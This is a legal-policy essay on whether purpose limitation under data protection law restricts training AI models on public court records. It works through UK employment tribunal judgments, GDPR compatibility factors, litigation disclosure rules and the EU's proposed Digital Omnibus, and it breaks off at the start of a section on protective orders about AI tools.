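# Purpose limitation and the use of public records to train AI models

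## How a record becomes public and what training does with it

Purpose limitation is a rule of data protection law that bars anyone who collects personal data for one stated purpose from using it for an incompatible one. Personal data means any information about an identifiable living person, including information that is already public. Courts, regulators and governments hold a great deal of it and release some for their own purposes, such as deciding a lawsuit or letting the public check a court's work. Developers of AI language models want the same records as training data, the text from which a model acquires its abilities. Legal systems disagree about whether the original purpose binds those developers, and the answer depends largely on which record is in dispute and how it became public.

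A woman who had worked for the Scottish Ambulance Service brought claims of unfair dismissal and disability-related harassment before an employment tribunal, which hears workplace disputes in Britain. She lost after a hearing in late 2022. The written judgment recounted her evidence of suicidal thoughts and an overdose, and it went onto the public register under her name. In 2024 she asked the tribunal to anonymise it, in part because the overdose came up when people searched for her on Google. The tribunal refused for lack of medical evidence, although she had offered to sell the family car to pay for a psychologist's report. In *DBP v Scottish Ambulance Service* (2025), Judge Barry Clarke of the Employment Appeal Tribunal found that refusal unfair, temporarily replaced her name with a cipher and sent the application to a different judge.

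Suppose her original judgment enters a training set. Researchers already use such records. Xie, Steffek and colleagues (2024), in *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, started from 52,339 employment tribunal cases heard between 2011 and 2023 and trained two language models on material drawn from 11,838 of them. Her case may or may not be included. She gave her evidence to win a claim against her employer, and the tribunal published it to account for its decision, but neither was trying to supply text to a software developer.

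### From the parties' files to a bulk download

Most documents in a lawsuit never become public. At the stage called discovery, or disclosure in England, each side must hand relevant documents to the other, and at first only the parties, their lawyers and their experts see them. The UK Supreme Court described the English rules in *Cape Intermediate Holdings Ltd v Dring* (2019), where a group representing asbestos victims wanted papers from a trial in which it had taken no part. A party may use documents it receives on disclosure only for that lawsuit. The restriction normally ends once someone reads the document to the court, or refers to it, at a public hearing, though a judge can keep it in force.

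Filing a document with the court gives the public only limited access to it. An outsider can ask for the parties' formal statements of their case, without the attachments, and for judgments and orders made in public. Anything else on the file requires the court's permission. The file also contains little of the evidence, because the court keeps only what it needs for its own purposes. One division of the High Court destroys its files after seven years.

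Anyone may watch a public hearing and pay for a transcript. During the trial, anyone may also inspect witness statements that stand in for spoken testimony. For other documents that the parties put before the judge and mention in argument, the Supreme Court favoured access but gave outsiders no automatic right. The person asking must explain how access would advance open justice, and the court weighs that against harm to others, including to their privacy. A document used in open court can therefore be very hard to get in practice, though access is becoming easier in some courts. Judiciary UK's *New pilot to provide greater access to Commercial Court case documents* (2025) announced a scheme that runs from January 2026 to December 2027, in which certain commercial courts put documents such as witness statements and written arguments online for non-parties.

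Judgments circulate most widely. Tribunal staff must enter every employment judgment in the register. A judge cannot keep one out, but can order a public version without the names. For decades the register sat in archive boxes in Bury St Edmunds and Glasgow, where anyone could read it but few did. Since February 2017 the government has published new decisions on a searchable website, *Employment tribunal decisions*, which listed 133,542 by August 2026. The move hardly changed the records' legal status, but Judge Clarke connected it with a rise in anonymity requests from people whose cases had ended long before. A claimant in the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *AEL v Flight Centre (UK) Ltd* (2024) reported being told that she had "zero chance" of a job because employers could see her past complaints. This is her own account, but her worry is understandable.

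The British authorities do restrict bulk access, meaning access to records by the thousand or million. The National Archives' Find Case Law service, which is separate from the employment register, holds many judgments, including the appeal ruling in the ambulance case. Anyone may read these judgments, download them one at a time as needed and build them into a commercial product. According to The National Archives' *When you need permission*, anyone who wants to run software across the collection needs a free licence, and the listed examples include "machine learning or AI training on judgment datasets". The National Archives' *Find case law licenses*, an undated reply to a freedom of information request, reported 34 ordinary licences, six for research and development, and one refusal.

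### Why courts are open, and why data has a purpose

The argument for open courts is about judges. In *Scott v Scott*, the leading English authority from 1913, Lord Shaw quoted Jeremy Bentham's line that "Publicity is the very soul of justice", by which Bentham meant that judges behave better when watched. The Supreme Court in *Cape* said open courts have two main purposes, though there may be others: to let the public hold judges to account, and to let people understand how the justice system works and why courts decide as they do.

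A court can make its decisions public without creating a dataset. The Council of Europe's *Publication of Judicial Decisions* (2023) distinguishes publicity, which the right to a fair trial requires, from online publication. In *Pretto v Italy* (1983), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a court can meet this requirement by depositing the full text of a decision in a registry where everyone may consult it. Open data, the idea that anyone may reuse information for any purpose, is much newer and broader. Besides scrutiny, the Council of Europe lists consistent case law and statistical analysis among the possible goals of publication, and a developer of legal software could fairly claim to help with consistency.

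Purpose limitation grew out of a worry about what computers would do to record-keeping. In 1973 a committee advising the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. The committee concluded that people should have a real say in what goes into records about them and in "how that information shall be used" (reproduced in The IT Law Wiki). The procedures it proposed became known as fair information practices. In 1980 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted guidelines that gave purpose limitation its lasting form. The guidelines, as reprinted in OECD (2013), state that whoever collects data should specify the purpose by the time of collection, and that later uses should keep to that purpose or to others "not incompatible" with it.

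The US Congress then applied the practices in earnest only to government and credit reporting, while European legislators extended them to nearly all handling of personal data, according to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025; first published 2019). The EU did this through a 1995 directive, later replaced by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has been enforceable since 2018. The UK keeps its own version of the GDPR. The GDPR includes a test for whether a new purpose for using data is close enough to the original one.

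The 1980 guidelines allow data to be put to new uses with the person's consent "or by the authority of law". Publishing employment judgments clearly fits the second exception, because a statute orders it. The guidelines do not settle whether that exception also covers someone who then copies the register for their own purposes, and most disputes over court records and AI are about some version of this question.

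### What a model keeps

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets those numbers. In the usual design, software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds the model a stretch of them. The model returns a probability for every token that could come next. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats the process with the next stretch. Developers often continue training a finished model on a smaller, specialised collection of text, which is known as fine-tuning.

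Training on a legal judgment slightly adjusts the same weights that every other passage adjusts, so the judgment is not stored as a separate file. A large model's training text usually has many more tokens than the model has weights, so the model cannot hold it all word for word. It mostly retains patterns, such as how a tribunal lays out its reasons or which remedies tend to follow which findings. The model will work just as well if the developer deletes the dataset after training.

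If a passage appears in the training text many times, the repeated adjustments to the model's weights can add up until the model predicts that exact sequence with near certainty. This is called memorization, which means that the weights encode a specific training passage. The sign of it is an unusually high probability of producing the passage. The probability that a model writes a given passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Suppose a passage has 50 tokens, or two or three lines of print. If the model gives each correct token a probability of one half, which would be respectable forecasting for ordinary prose, the whole passage has a chance of about one in a quadrillion. At 99 per cent for each token, the chance is about 60 per cent.

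Extraction means getting a model to output a passage it memorized, typically by typing the opening words and letting it continue. A model can memorize a passage that nobody ever extracts because nobody tries the right opening. It can also learn a fact without memorizing the wording. For example, it might connect a claimant's name with an overdose and answer a question about her in new sentences. This would not count as extraction, though the difference would probably not matter to her.

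How much of this happens depends on what the developer trains the model to do. In the employment study, Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 to reduce each judgment to short statements of the facts and claims. They fine-tuned BERT and T5 on those statements to label each outcome as a win, a loss or a partial win for the claimant, or as something else. This is very different from training a chatbot to continue the text of full judgments, although a dataset licence might well describe both as "AI training".

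Retrieval does not change the model's weights. The developer keeps the judgments in a database, and when a user asks a question, a search tool fetches relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. Many British licensees work this way. Blue J, a tax research company, told The National Archives that it relies on retrieval from a curated database, while another company, Naic, planned to fine-tune or train a model on selected legal texts.

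Retrieval is easy to correct, which is a great advantage for someone like the ambulance worker. If a court withdraws a judgment, the Find Case Law staff e-mail licence holders, and a licensee can delete the document from its database that afternoon. A model trained on the judgment stays the same until somebody retrains or alters it. But retrieval is designed to show users the actual text, including names. One licensee, Liga Zakon, described a product that would show users when the same person appears in several rulings, which could expose that person more than much model training would.

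### Whether the limit survives publication

Official British documents contain the main answers to whether purpose limitation survives publication, and the bluntest is that it does not. GOV.UK tells visitors to the employment register that decisions "are not affected by GDPR rules and cannot be removed". A ministerial answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*, explains that the GDPR exempts personal data that the law requires someone to disclose, and that the law requires this register. The position has some sense, since it seems odd to let anyone read a page and then police what they do with it. But the minister was answering a question about the government's own database, and the exemption he described covers the body that has the duty to publish. Extending it to a company with no such duty requires a further argument.

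Another branch of the same government acts as though the purpose limit still applies after a record is published. The Department for Business and Trade's *DBT Employment Tribunal data research privacy notice*, updated in February 2025, covers the department's own downloads of these published decisions. The department treats them as personal data, including health information. It claims its own legal basis for using them, describes research and statistics as compatible purposes, and accepts that people may in some circumstances object or ask for erasure. It uses a language model, Llama, to extract figures from the judgments, and runs it on its own servers so that no outside company sees the text. The National Archives' *Open Justice Licence v2.0*, which sets the terms for Find Case Law, similarly leaves reusers to make sure they have a legal basis and a valid purpose for using any personal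 data. This approach lacks a clear account of which purpose still applies. Public scrutiny of judges is a loose description, and it is hard to say whether it covers a legal chatbot.

The remaining answer is that it depends on the use, the scale and the safeguards. Find Case Law's licensing rules take this approach by letting individuals read freely but requiring bulk users to answer questions first. So does the Cambridge Law Corpus, which supplied the cases for the employment study. It holds more than 350,000 UK judgments, according to *Automatic Information Extraction From Employment Tribunal Judgements Using Large Language Models* (2024). Östling and colleagues (2023) note in *The Cambridge Law Corpus* that British courts do not anonymise their cases, and they give access only to researchers who agree not to identify people and whose dean confirms ethical clearance.

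Scale was a concern before language models. In *Online Tribunal Judgments and the Limits of Open Justice*, Adams warns that firms that screen job applicants could use the employment register as a blacklist of people who have sued. She would start by systematically anonymising the published decisions. This would also help with training, though it would weaken the British practice of naming the parties. Without anonymisation, only the conditions on access protect the people named. The Cambridge researchers can decide who opens their corpus and what those people promise, but a model trained on it may later answer questions from members of the public who have made no such promises.

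## The European test for reusing personal data

EU law adopted almost word for word the OECD's formula that later uses of data should be "not incompatible" with the first. Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires anyone collecting personal data to do so for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and prohibits further processing (use for another purpose) that is incompatible with them. The double negative leaves some room, because a new purpose can be quite different from the original without being incompatible with it. The Article 29 Working Party, the committee of national regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board, thought in its Opinion 03/2013 that legislators had chosen the wording to allow this flexibility.

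Both purposes must be specific enough to compare. Under guidance on training data from the CNIL, the French data protection authority, a developer whose model has no single intended use must name the type of system and the capabilities it can reasonably foresee. "Development of a generative AI model" is too vague, but a large language model able to answer questions, generate text, translate and summarise is specific enough. This standard is easy to meet, since the second description fits nearly every chatbot on the market, but it does make the developer write down a purpose that others can compare with the court's.

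Article 6(4) governs the comparison, which lawyers call the compatibility test. No test is necessary if the person consents to the new use, or if a law permits it and that law is a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public interests, such as court proceedings. In other cases the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data, must consider at least five factors:

1. any link between the old purpose and the new one;
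2. the context of collection, especially the relationship between the people and the controller;
3. the nature of the data, especially whether they concern matters such as health or crime;
4. the possible consequences for the people;
5. the safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

The article gives the factors no weights and sets no score at which a use fails.

In *Digi* (case C-77/21), decided in October 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained how closely a later use of personal data must be linked to the purpose of collection. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database after a server fault in 2018 and failed to delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker told the company that he had accessed the records of about 322,000 people. The court held that the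 link must be concrete, logical and sufficiently close, so that the later use does not depart from what customers can legitimately expect. Testing and repairing a customer database is linked in this way to serving the customers, because errors in it could disrupt the service they pay for. The court left the final assessment to the Hungarian judges. But the GDPR's separate rule on storage barred Digi from keeping the copy for longer than the tests and repairs required.

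### One set of judgments, two products

The UK's version of the GDPR has the same five factors. Suppose a legal search tool reuses the British employment judgments to let lawyers look up how tribunals decided similar claims, and a general chatbot is later trained on the full text.

The tribunal publishes its judgments to account for its decisions and to show how the law works. A lawyer who searches for rulings on late disability claims is using the register for that purpose, only faster. The chatbot's link to that purpose is weak, because its developer wants well-formed English and examples of reasoning, which planning appeals would provide about as well. Users may ask the chatbot about unfair dismissal, and then the judgments do help to explain the law to the public. That supports training on the tribunals' legal reasoning, but it hardly supports training on the claimants' names and medical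 histories.

The context counts against both products. A worker who wants compensation for unfair dismissal has to go to the tribunal, which has to publish its ruling. She has no relationship with the company behind either product. She might expect lawyers, journalists and perhaps a future employer to read the ruling. Someone whose case ended in 2012, when the register was kept in boxes, could not have expected even online publication.

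The nature of the data is the same for both, because the text is the same. The ambulance worker's judgment mentioned an overdose, and other judgments describe pregnancies, union activity or an accusation of theft. A tribunal needs evidence about a person's health to decide a disability claim.

The search tool may have worse consequences than the chatbot. If it accepts names as queries, it gives employers a quick way to screen out applicants who have sued, which is the danger Adams described. The chatbot probably won't be able to reproduce a judgment that appeared once in its training data. But its output about a claimant may be wrong, will lack the rest of the ruling, and may reach people who weren't looking for a court case.

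Safeguards are the factor a company controls, and they can change the result. The search company can block queries by name and delete a judgment on the day the court withdraws it. Before training, the chatbot's developer can replace names with codes and leave out the disability cases. After training, it can still filter the answers, but it can do much less. The article refers to the existence of safeguards, so a promise to add them later should count for little.

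On this assessment, a search tool without name queries passes fairly comfortably, and one with them is doubtful. A chatbot trained on the raw text probably fails. A chatbot trained on judgments without names might well pass, in which case the rule has worked without a ban, because the developer has removed details that were unnecessary for training. Another assessor could give more weight to the weak link between the original and new purposes and fail that version too.

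### Research, health data and convictions

Under Article 5(1)(b), further processing for archiving in the public interest, for scientific or historical research, or for statistics also does not count as incompatible with the original purpose, provided the controller respects Article 89. That article requires safeguards, above all to keep the amount of personal data to a minimum. Researchers should replace names with codes if the work allows it, and if they can do the work without identifying anyone, they must. The employment study by Xie and colleagues fits this provision well, because the researchers wanted patterns in outcomes and the Cambridge corpus is open only to people who promise not to identify anyone.

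A company could try the same route, since under the GDPR's preamble research can include privately funded work and technological development. CNIL will often presume a research purpose for a university or a publicly funded project. Other private projects must in principle meet all five of these criteria: novelty, creativity, uncertainty about the outcome, a systematic method, and results that others can reproduce or transfer to a wider field. CNIL's example of a project that could qualify is a proof of concept showing that machine learning can work with less training data. A company that trains a chatbot for sale, and publishes neither its data nor its method, would struggle to meet the last criterion.

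Training a language model is a form of statistical estimation, which gives developers an argument for using the exception for statistical purposes. The Working Party accepted that these purposes can be commercial and gave market research as an example. However, the GDPR's preamble describes statistical results as aggregate data that nobody uses to support decisions about a particular person. A model that can answer questions about a named claimant produces more than aggregates. The exception therefore suits developers who can show that their model does not do this, and most developers of general chatbots cannot.

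The five factors may still matter when data is reused for genuine research. In a preliminary opinion of 2020, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection regulator for the EU's own institutions, advised researchers to consider them, particularly when reusing data collected for a very different purpose. A court judgment published so that people can check on judges is a fair example of such data.

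A use that passes the compatibility test can still violate Article 9 of the GDPR, which prohibits processing special categories of data, including data about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, union membership and sex life, unless an exception applies. Courts have an exception for their judicial work. Another covers data that the person has manifestly made public, but the tribunal, not the ambulance worker, published the information about her overdose, and she asked it to remove her name. The research exception needs a basis in EU or national law. None of these exceptions easily fits a commercial developer, and I suspect that Article 9 is a bigger obstacle to training on employment judgments than purpose limitation is.

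The Court of Justice has applied the prohibition on processing sensitive data more strictly in some cases than in others. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Applied literally to web-scale training data, this rule would make almost every large language model unlawful. In *GC and Others* (2019), the court held that a search engine must respect the prohibition only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, which in practice means when someone asks it to remove a link. AI developers prefer to compare themselves with search engines because that standard is more lenient.

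Article 10 is stricter still, allowing only an official authority to process data about criminal convictions and offences unless a law with appropriate safeguards authorises someone else. In a 2021 Latvian case, the court held that the state could not disclose drivers' penalty points to anyone who asked, or pass them to companies for reuse. Article 10 matters most for criminal judgments, which Swedish courts release in large numbers.

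### Whether the purpose follows the data

The worked example assumed that the developer must compare its purpose with the tribunal's, which is open to dispute. A company that scrapes the register collects the data itself, for training. If training counts as the original purpose, the company has no earlier purpose to compare it with, and purpose limitation binds only the tribunal, which must ask whether putting judgments online is compatible with deciding cases.

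Article 14 gives this reading some support. It requires controllers who get data from someone other than the person concerned to tell that person their purposes, and to tell her again before using the data for a purpose other than the one they obtained it for. This wording implies that each controller has a starting purpose of its own. *Google Spain*, decided in 2014, gives similar support. A man objected that a search for his name led to old newspaper notices of a forced property sale, which the paper had printed on a ministry's order. The Court of Justice treated Google as a controller in its own right and looked for a legal basis in Google's interests. It did not test whether indexing was compatible with the ministry's reason for publishing.

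On the other side, Article 5(1)(b) attaches the purpose to the data without mentioning any particular controller, and Article 6(4) refers to the purpose for which the data were "initially collected". The Working Party treated every operation after collection as further processing, and insisted that personal data stay protected after publication. If a new controller could start with a new purpose, a company could also avoid the rule by passing data to another company. The GDPR mostly prevents this, because handing over the data is itself a use that must be compatible with the original purpose. That test is harder to apply when a tribunal publishes a judgment on an open website, because the tribunal discloses it to everyone at once and never learns what any reader wants it for.

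*Norra Stockholm Bygg*, case C-268/21, is the closest the Court of Justice has come to the problem. Swedish tax law required a construction company to keep an electronic register of who was on site. In a dispute over the company's bill, the customer asked a Swedish court to order production of the register to show that the builders had worked fewer hours than the company charged for. In March 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing tax records as evidence was a use for a new purpose, and so needed a basis in national law that was necessary and proportionate. The Swedish judge also had to weigh the workers' interests and consider whether other evidence, such as witnesses, would be enough. The judge could have names replaced with codes, limit public access to the file, or order the parties to use the data only as evidence.

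So the tax purpose still mattered after the register went to a new user. But the case concerned an order to the company that held the data, and the judge could attach conditions to that order. The case does not settle what rules apply to a third party who downloads a document that a court has already published.

Regulators have mostly avoided answering the question directly. In separate guidance on reusing datasets, the French authority expects a company to apply the compatibility test to data it collected itself. A company that downloads a dataset someone else put online has a lighter duty. It must check that the dataset is not manifestly unlawful, for example because it was leaked, and must have its own legal basis for using it. The UK Parliament addressed the question directly in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which amended Article 5 of the UK GDPR so that what counts is the controller's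 own purpose in collecting the data, whether from the person or from elsewhere. Under UK law, the compatibility test for scraped data therefore starts from the scraper's own purpose.

Scholars disagree about how well purpose limitation still works. Tal Zarsky, in *Incompatible* (2017), argued that it fits badly with large-scale data analysis, whose users often cannot know in advance what they will find. Michèle Finck and Asia Biega, in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021), rejected the claim that the principle is obsolete but accepted that there are limits to putting it into practice. The American law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue in *The Great Scrape* that scraping breaks nearly every basic privacy principle, including the limits on secondary use.

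The narrow reading, on which only the tribunal has to respect the tribunal's purpose, fits Article 14 and *Google Spain* somewhat better. The tribunal's purpose still matters to others under this reading. A scraper without consent will usually rely on legitimate interest, a legal basis that requires it to weigh its interests against those of the people in the data. Under the GDPR's preamble, that weighing includes people's reasonable expectations, and the ambulance worker's expectations come largely from why the tribunal published. But an incompatible use is unlawful however valuable it is, whereas an unexpected use can still be justified if the developer's interest is strong enough.

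### Legitimate interest and models built unlawfully

The European Data Protection Board explained how that weighing works for AI in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. The Board expressly excluded several subjects, including the compatibility test and special categories of data. Those two are the hardest for anyone who wants to train on court records, so the main European opinion on AI training only partly covers their case.

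A developer who relies on legitimate interest must meet three conditions. First, the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The Board gave the example of building a conversational agent to help users. The Court of Justice had held two months earlier that a purely commercial interest can qualify, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that sold members' data to sponsors. Second, the processing must be necessary, so it fails if the developer could reach the same goal with less personal data or none. Most uses of employment judgments would seem to work just as well with the names removed. Third, the interests and rights of the people whose data is used must not override the developer's interest.

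For this last step the Board listed circumstances that shape what people can reasonably expect, including whether the data were public, where they came from, and whether people know their data are online. It also listed measures that help the developer, including leaving time between collection and training, letting people object in advance, and skipping websites whose subject matter makes them particularly intrusive. Websites that publish disability judgments would be obvious ones to skip.

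The Board also considered models that were trained unlawfully. The consequences depend largely on whether the finished model still contains personal data, which regulators must decide for each model. If it does and the same company deploys it, the regulator has to judge case by case how far the breach affects the later use. A different company that deploys the model should first check how the developer built it, including whether a court or regulator has already found a breach. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach does not make later processing unlawful. Regulators can fine the developer, or order it to erase the unlawfully processed data or the whole model. The exception for anonymous models is generous, because a developer who trains on records it had no right to use may face a fine but can keep the product if the weights contain no personal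 data.

Meta announced that from 27 May 2025 it would train its models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. A consumer association from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training, and on 23 May the court refused. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training and no equally effective but less intrusive way to pursue it. The court relied on several safeguards. Meta would use only public posts, which search engines could also find, and it removed direct identifiers such as names and e-mail addresses. It had told users about the training through the apps and by e-mail, and they could object or make their posts private.

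The court followed the search engine cases on sensitive data. It held that users who post publicly about their own health have made that information public themselves. If a post reveals something sensitive about a third person, the prohibition on processing sensitive data takes effect only when that person asks for removal. This is convenient for developers, but it considerably extends the earlier case law, because a search engine can drop a link within minutes, while a developer cannot readily remove a sentence from a trained model. The ruling was a summary decision in urgent proceedings and does not bind other courts.

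The Cologne ruling should not be read as general permission to train on anything public. Facebook users had chosen to post, received a notice and could object through a form. The people in the employment register had no such choice, and a company scraping it would have no practical way to notify them. A developer could still copy some of Meta's limits by removing names and honouring objections.

### The Digital Omnibus

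In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. One of them, a new Article 88c of the GDPR, would recognise developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, developers would still have to show that using the data is necessary, weigh their interests against those of the people whose data they use, and give those people an unconditional right to object.

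Article 88c concerns the legal basis, the ground on which a company may process the data at all, while purpose limitation concerns how far a new use may stray from the original purpose. A controller has to respect both rules, and a legitimate interest does not make an incompatible purpose compatible. A company that wants to train a chatbot on its customer records would have a firmer legal basis under Article 88c, but it would still have to apply the five factors. The article would matter more for a scraper with no earlier purpose of its own because, on the narrow reading, the legal basis is the main constraint.

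In April 2026 the presidency of the Council of the EU, through which the member states negotiate, proposed dropping the clause. It argued that regulators had already accepted legitimate interest for AI, that the GDPR should stay neutral between technologies, and that an unconditional right to object might be hard to implement (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). In February the EU's data protection regulators had also seen no need for the clause, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. By 21 May a new compromise text had brought the idea back, as Tar and Newman (2026) reported.

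In June, the Council of the EU's draft *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) covered legitimate interest for AI in its preamble. The draft allows developers to rely on legitimate interest "where appropriate", unless the person's rights override it, and states that they must still meet all the GDPR's other requirements and principles, including purpose limitation. Truth on the Market, which wanted more reform, objected in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that much of the substance had moved into explanatory passages and regulators' guidance, which do not bind in the way an article does.

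The Council's position of 21 October 2026 puts the clause back among the articles, as Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that the weighing of interests remains because it is part of the legal basis that the new article refers to. The Council also added safeguards and the right to object under the existing Article 21, whichever legal basis a developer uses. That right is weaker than the unconditional one the Commission had proposed, because a person generally has to give reasons arising from her own situation and the company can refuse if it shows compelling grounds.

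Max Schrems's privacy group noyb called the result "digital expropriation". In *AI* (2026), noyb argues that AI companies' interests would in effect always prevail, even over people who were never their customers and over data from decades ago. It adds that the references to existing rights and duties are no real safeguard, since those would apply anyway. It is right about the safeguards, but the claim that companies would always prevail goes further than the clause as Cornelißen describes it, because a developer could still lose the weighing. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the European digital rights network EDRi, objects more carefully that a special rule for AI risks creating a presumption that large-scale reuse is acceptable. A regulator or judge weighing a claimant's privacy against an interest that legislators have specifically named may well give that interest more weight than before.

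A less noticed amendment in the June draft does change purpose limitation. It rewrites Article 5(1)(b) so that further processing for archiving, research or statistics counts as compatible "independent of the conditions of Article 6(4)", subject to the Article 89 safeguards. Researchers would no longer have reason to work through the five factors, as the Supervisor advised in 2020. If the change becomes law, much will depend on who counts as a researcher. The Commission's definition included technological development and research with a commercial interest. The Council's June version requires autonomous and independent work, a systematic method, and verifiable and transparent results, though the preamble still allows for private companies and commercial uses of the outcome. Training a model on court records might meet that definition if the developer publishes its methods and results, but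 should not if the developer keeps them secret.

The proposed exception for sensitive data would be of limited help with court records. In the June draft, it covers only "incidental and residual" processing of such data. Developers would have to take steps to avoid collecting sensitive data, for example by filtering, and remove any they find. If removal is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, they would have to stop the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. The exception suits a web crawl that happens to pick up some medical details, but someone who downloads thousands of disability judgments knows that they contain health evidence and could hardly call processing it incidental.

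Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to the package's AI clause because the GDPR does not regulate particular technologies, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, while Spain wanted companies to justify any use of real data and to anonymise that data. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany had just proposed exempting certain companies, charities and individuals from the GDPR altogether, so its vote was not a defence of privacy.

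None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has to settle its own position before it can negotiate with the Council, and its two lead negotiators disagree widely. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, has ruled out compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, from the centre-right, wants real deregulation and argues that Europe cannot have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. Members have tabled 1,840 amendments (Alexandersson 2026, *EU:s nya dataskyddsregler*). In March the heads of government asked for a deal before the end of 2026, but Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027.

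## Documents disclosed between the parties to a lawsuit

Courts limited the use of litigation documents long before data protection law existed. A lawsuit forces each side to hand over papers it would rather keep private, so English judges treated anyone who received them as having promised the court to use them only for the case. Lawyers call this promise the implied undertaking because no one states it, and breaking it is contempt of court. The undertaking covers every disclosed document, whereas the GDPR covers only personal data, so it protects a company's price list in the same way as a patient's notes.

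In *Home Office v Harman* (1983), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the rule even to documents that had been read aloud in court. Harriet Harman was the solicitor for a prisoner who was suing the Home Office over his treatment. The government disclosed documents to her, and she let a journalist look at them after the prisoner's barrister had read them out in court. A narrow majority held that the undertaking still bound her, even though a reporter in the courtroom could have written down the same words. A later change to the court rules reversed the decision.

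The current version, which the Supreme Court described in *Cape*, is Rule 31.22 of *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998* (1998). Besides the exception for documents that come up at a public hearing, it allows other uses if the court gives permission, or if the party who disclosed the document and its owner both agree.

English judges take a broad view of collateral use, which means using a disclosed document for a purpose other than the lawsuit. The law firm HSF Kramer (2018) described a dispute between ECU Group and HSBC in which one party had used disclosed documents to get advice on possible claims in the United States. The court gave permission retrospectively, but only on condition that the party ended the American lawyers' engagement and showed their advice to nobody else without the court's consent.

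If taking legal advice can be collateral use, training a commercial model on an opponent's documents certainly is. Searching or summarising the documents with an AI tool for the case is within the permitted purpose. Fine-tuning is harder to classify. A law firm could reasonably fine-tune a model on some of an opponent's files to help sort the rest. But if it keeps the model for its next client, it would probably need permission, because those files helped to set the model's weights.

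### The Canadian version

The fullest explanation of the undertaking comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *Juman v. Doucette* (2008). A 16-month-old child had a seizure while in the care of a childcare worker in British Columbia, and doctors later found a brain injury. In the civil claim that followed, the worker had to answer questions under oath for four days and could not refuse to answer even when the answers might incriminate her. The claim settled without a trial. The Vancouver police were investigating her, and the province's attorney general asked the courts to release the transcripts to the police.

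The Supreme Court refused, reasoning that the law compels a litigant's answers solely for the civil action, so the invasion of her privacy should go no further than that action requires. This is in effect purpose limitation. The court also reasoned that people who expect their answers to stay within the case will give fuller and more honest ones. It added that litigants now often produce too many documents to check thoroughly first. A company that expected its opponent to train a model on its files would have a strong motive to check every page, or to withhold some.

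The undertaking covers harmless information as well as secrets, and it still applies after a settlement. A court will release a party from it only if a public interest outweighs privacy and the other values the rule protects. Otherwise it ends when the opponent makes the material part of the court record at trial. The Canadian judges expressly declined to follow *Harman* on this point. In a dispute involving Rio Tinto Alcan, the Federal Court of Canada held that in its own proceedings the undertaking ends when a party files the material in open court.

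The undertaking binds only the parties. The police in *Juman* had not given one and could still apply for a search warrant. A developer who obtained the transcripts would not have broken an undertaking either, but the litigant who passed them on would have.

### Protective orders in the United States

In American federal courts, a party to a lawsuit can demand almost anything relevant that isn't legally privileged, however private it is. The party that receives documents this way can generally do as it likes with them unless a judge orders otherwise. Anyone who wants a limit has to ask for a protective order and show good cause under Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whereas in England and Canada the person who wants to reuse a document has to go to court.

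The leading case on these orders is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984). Keith Rhinehart, who led a small religious group called the Aquarian Foundation, sued two newspapers over articles about his seances and a show he put on at a prison. The newspapers demanded the names of the group's donors and members, and said they intended to use what they learned in future articles. The trial judge at first refused a protective order because the group had described the harm too vaguely. Members then gave sworn accounts of threats and assaults, and the judge ordered the newspapers to use the donor and membership information only to prepare and try the case.

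The newspapers argued that this violated their freedom of speech, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Litigants get discovery only because lawmakers chose to allow it, as "a matter of legislative grace", so they have no constitutional right to information made available only for trying a lawsuit. A protective order is constitutional if the judge finds good cause, the order covers only pretrial discovery in a civil case, and the party remains free to publish the same information obtained from another source.

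Washington State's supreme court had come closer to purpose limitation, suggesting one could argue that people who receive information the government has compelled others to provide give up the right to use it for any unauthorised purpose. The U.S. Supreme Court noted the argument without adopting it. Its narrower ruling lets a judge forbid a newspaper to publish discovery material. A judge could presumably also forbid a party to train an AI model on that material, but someone has to ask for the order.

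### What judges have ordered about AI tools

Litigants began to ask for protection in 2025, though usually against a different danger, that an opponent would paste their documents into a chatbot. Between 2025 and early 2026, at least five federal district courts issued or analysed clauses on the subject, according to Kilpatrick's *Protective Orders in the Age of Generative AI*.

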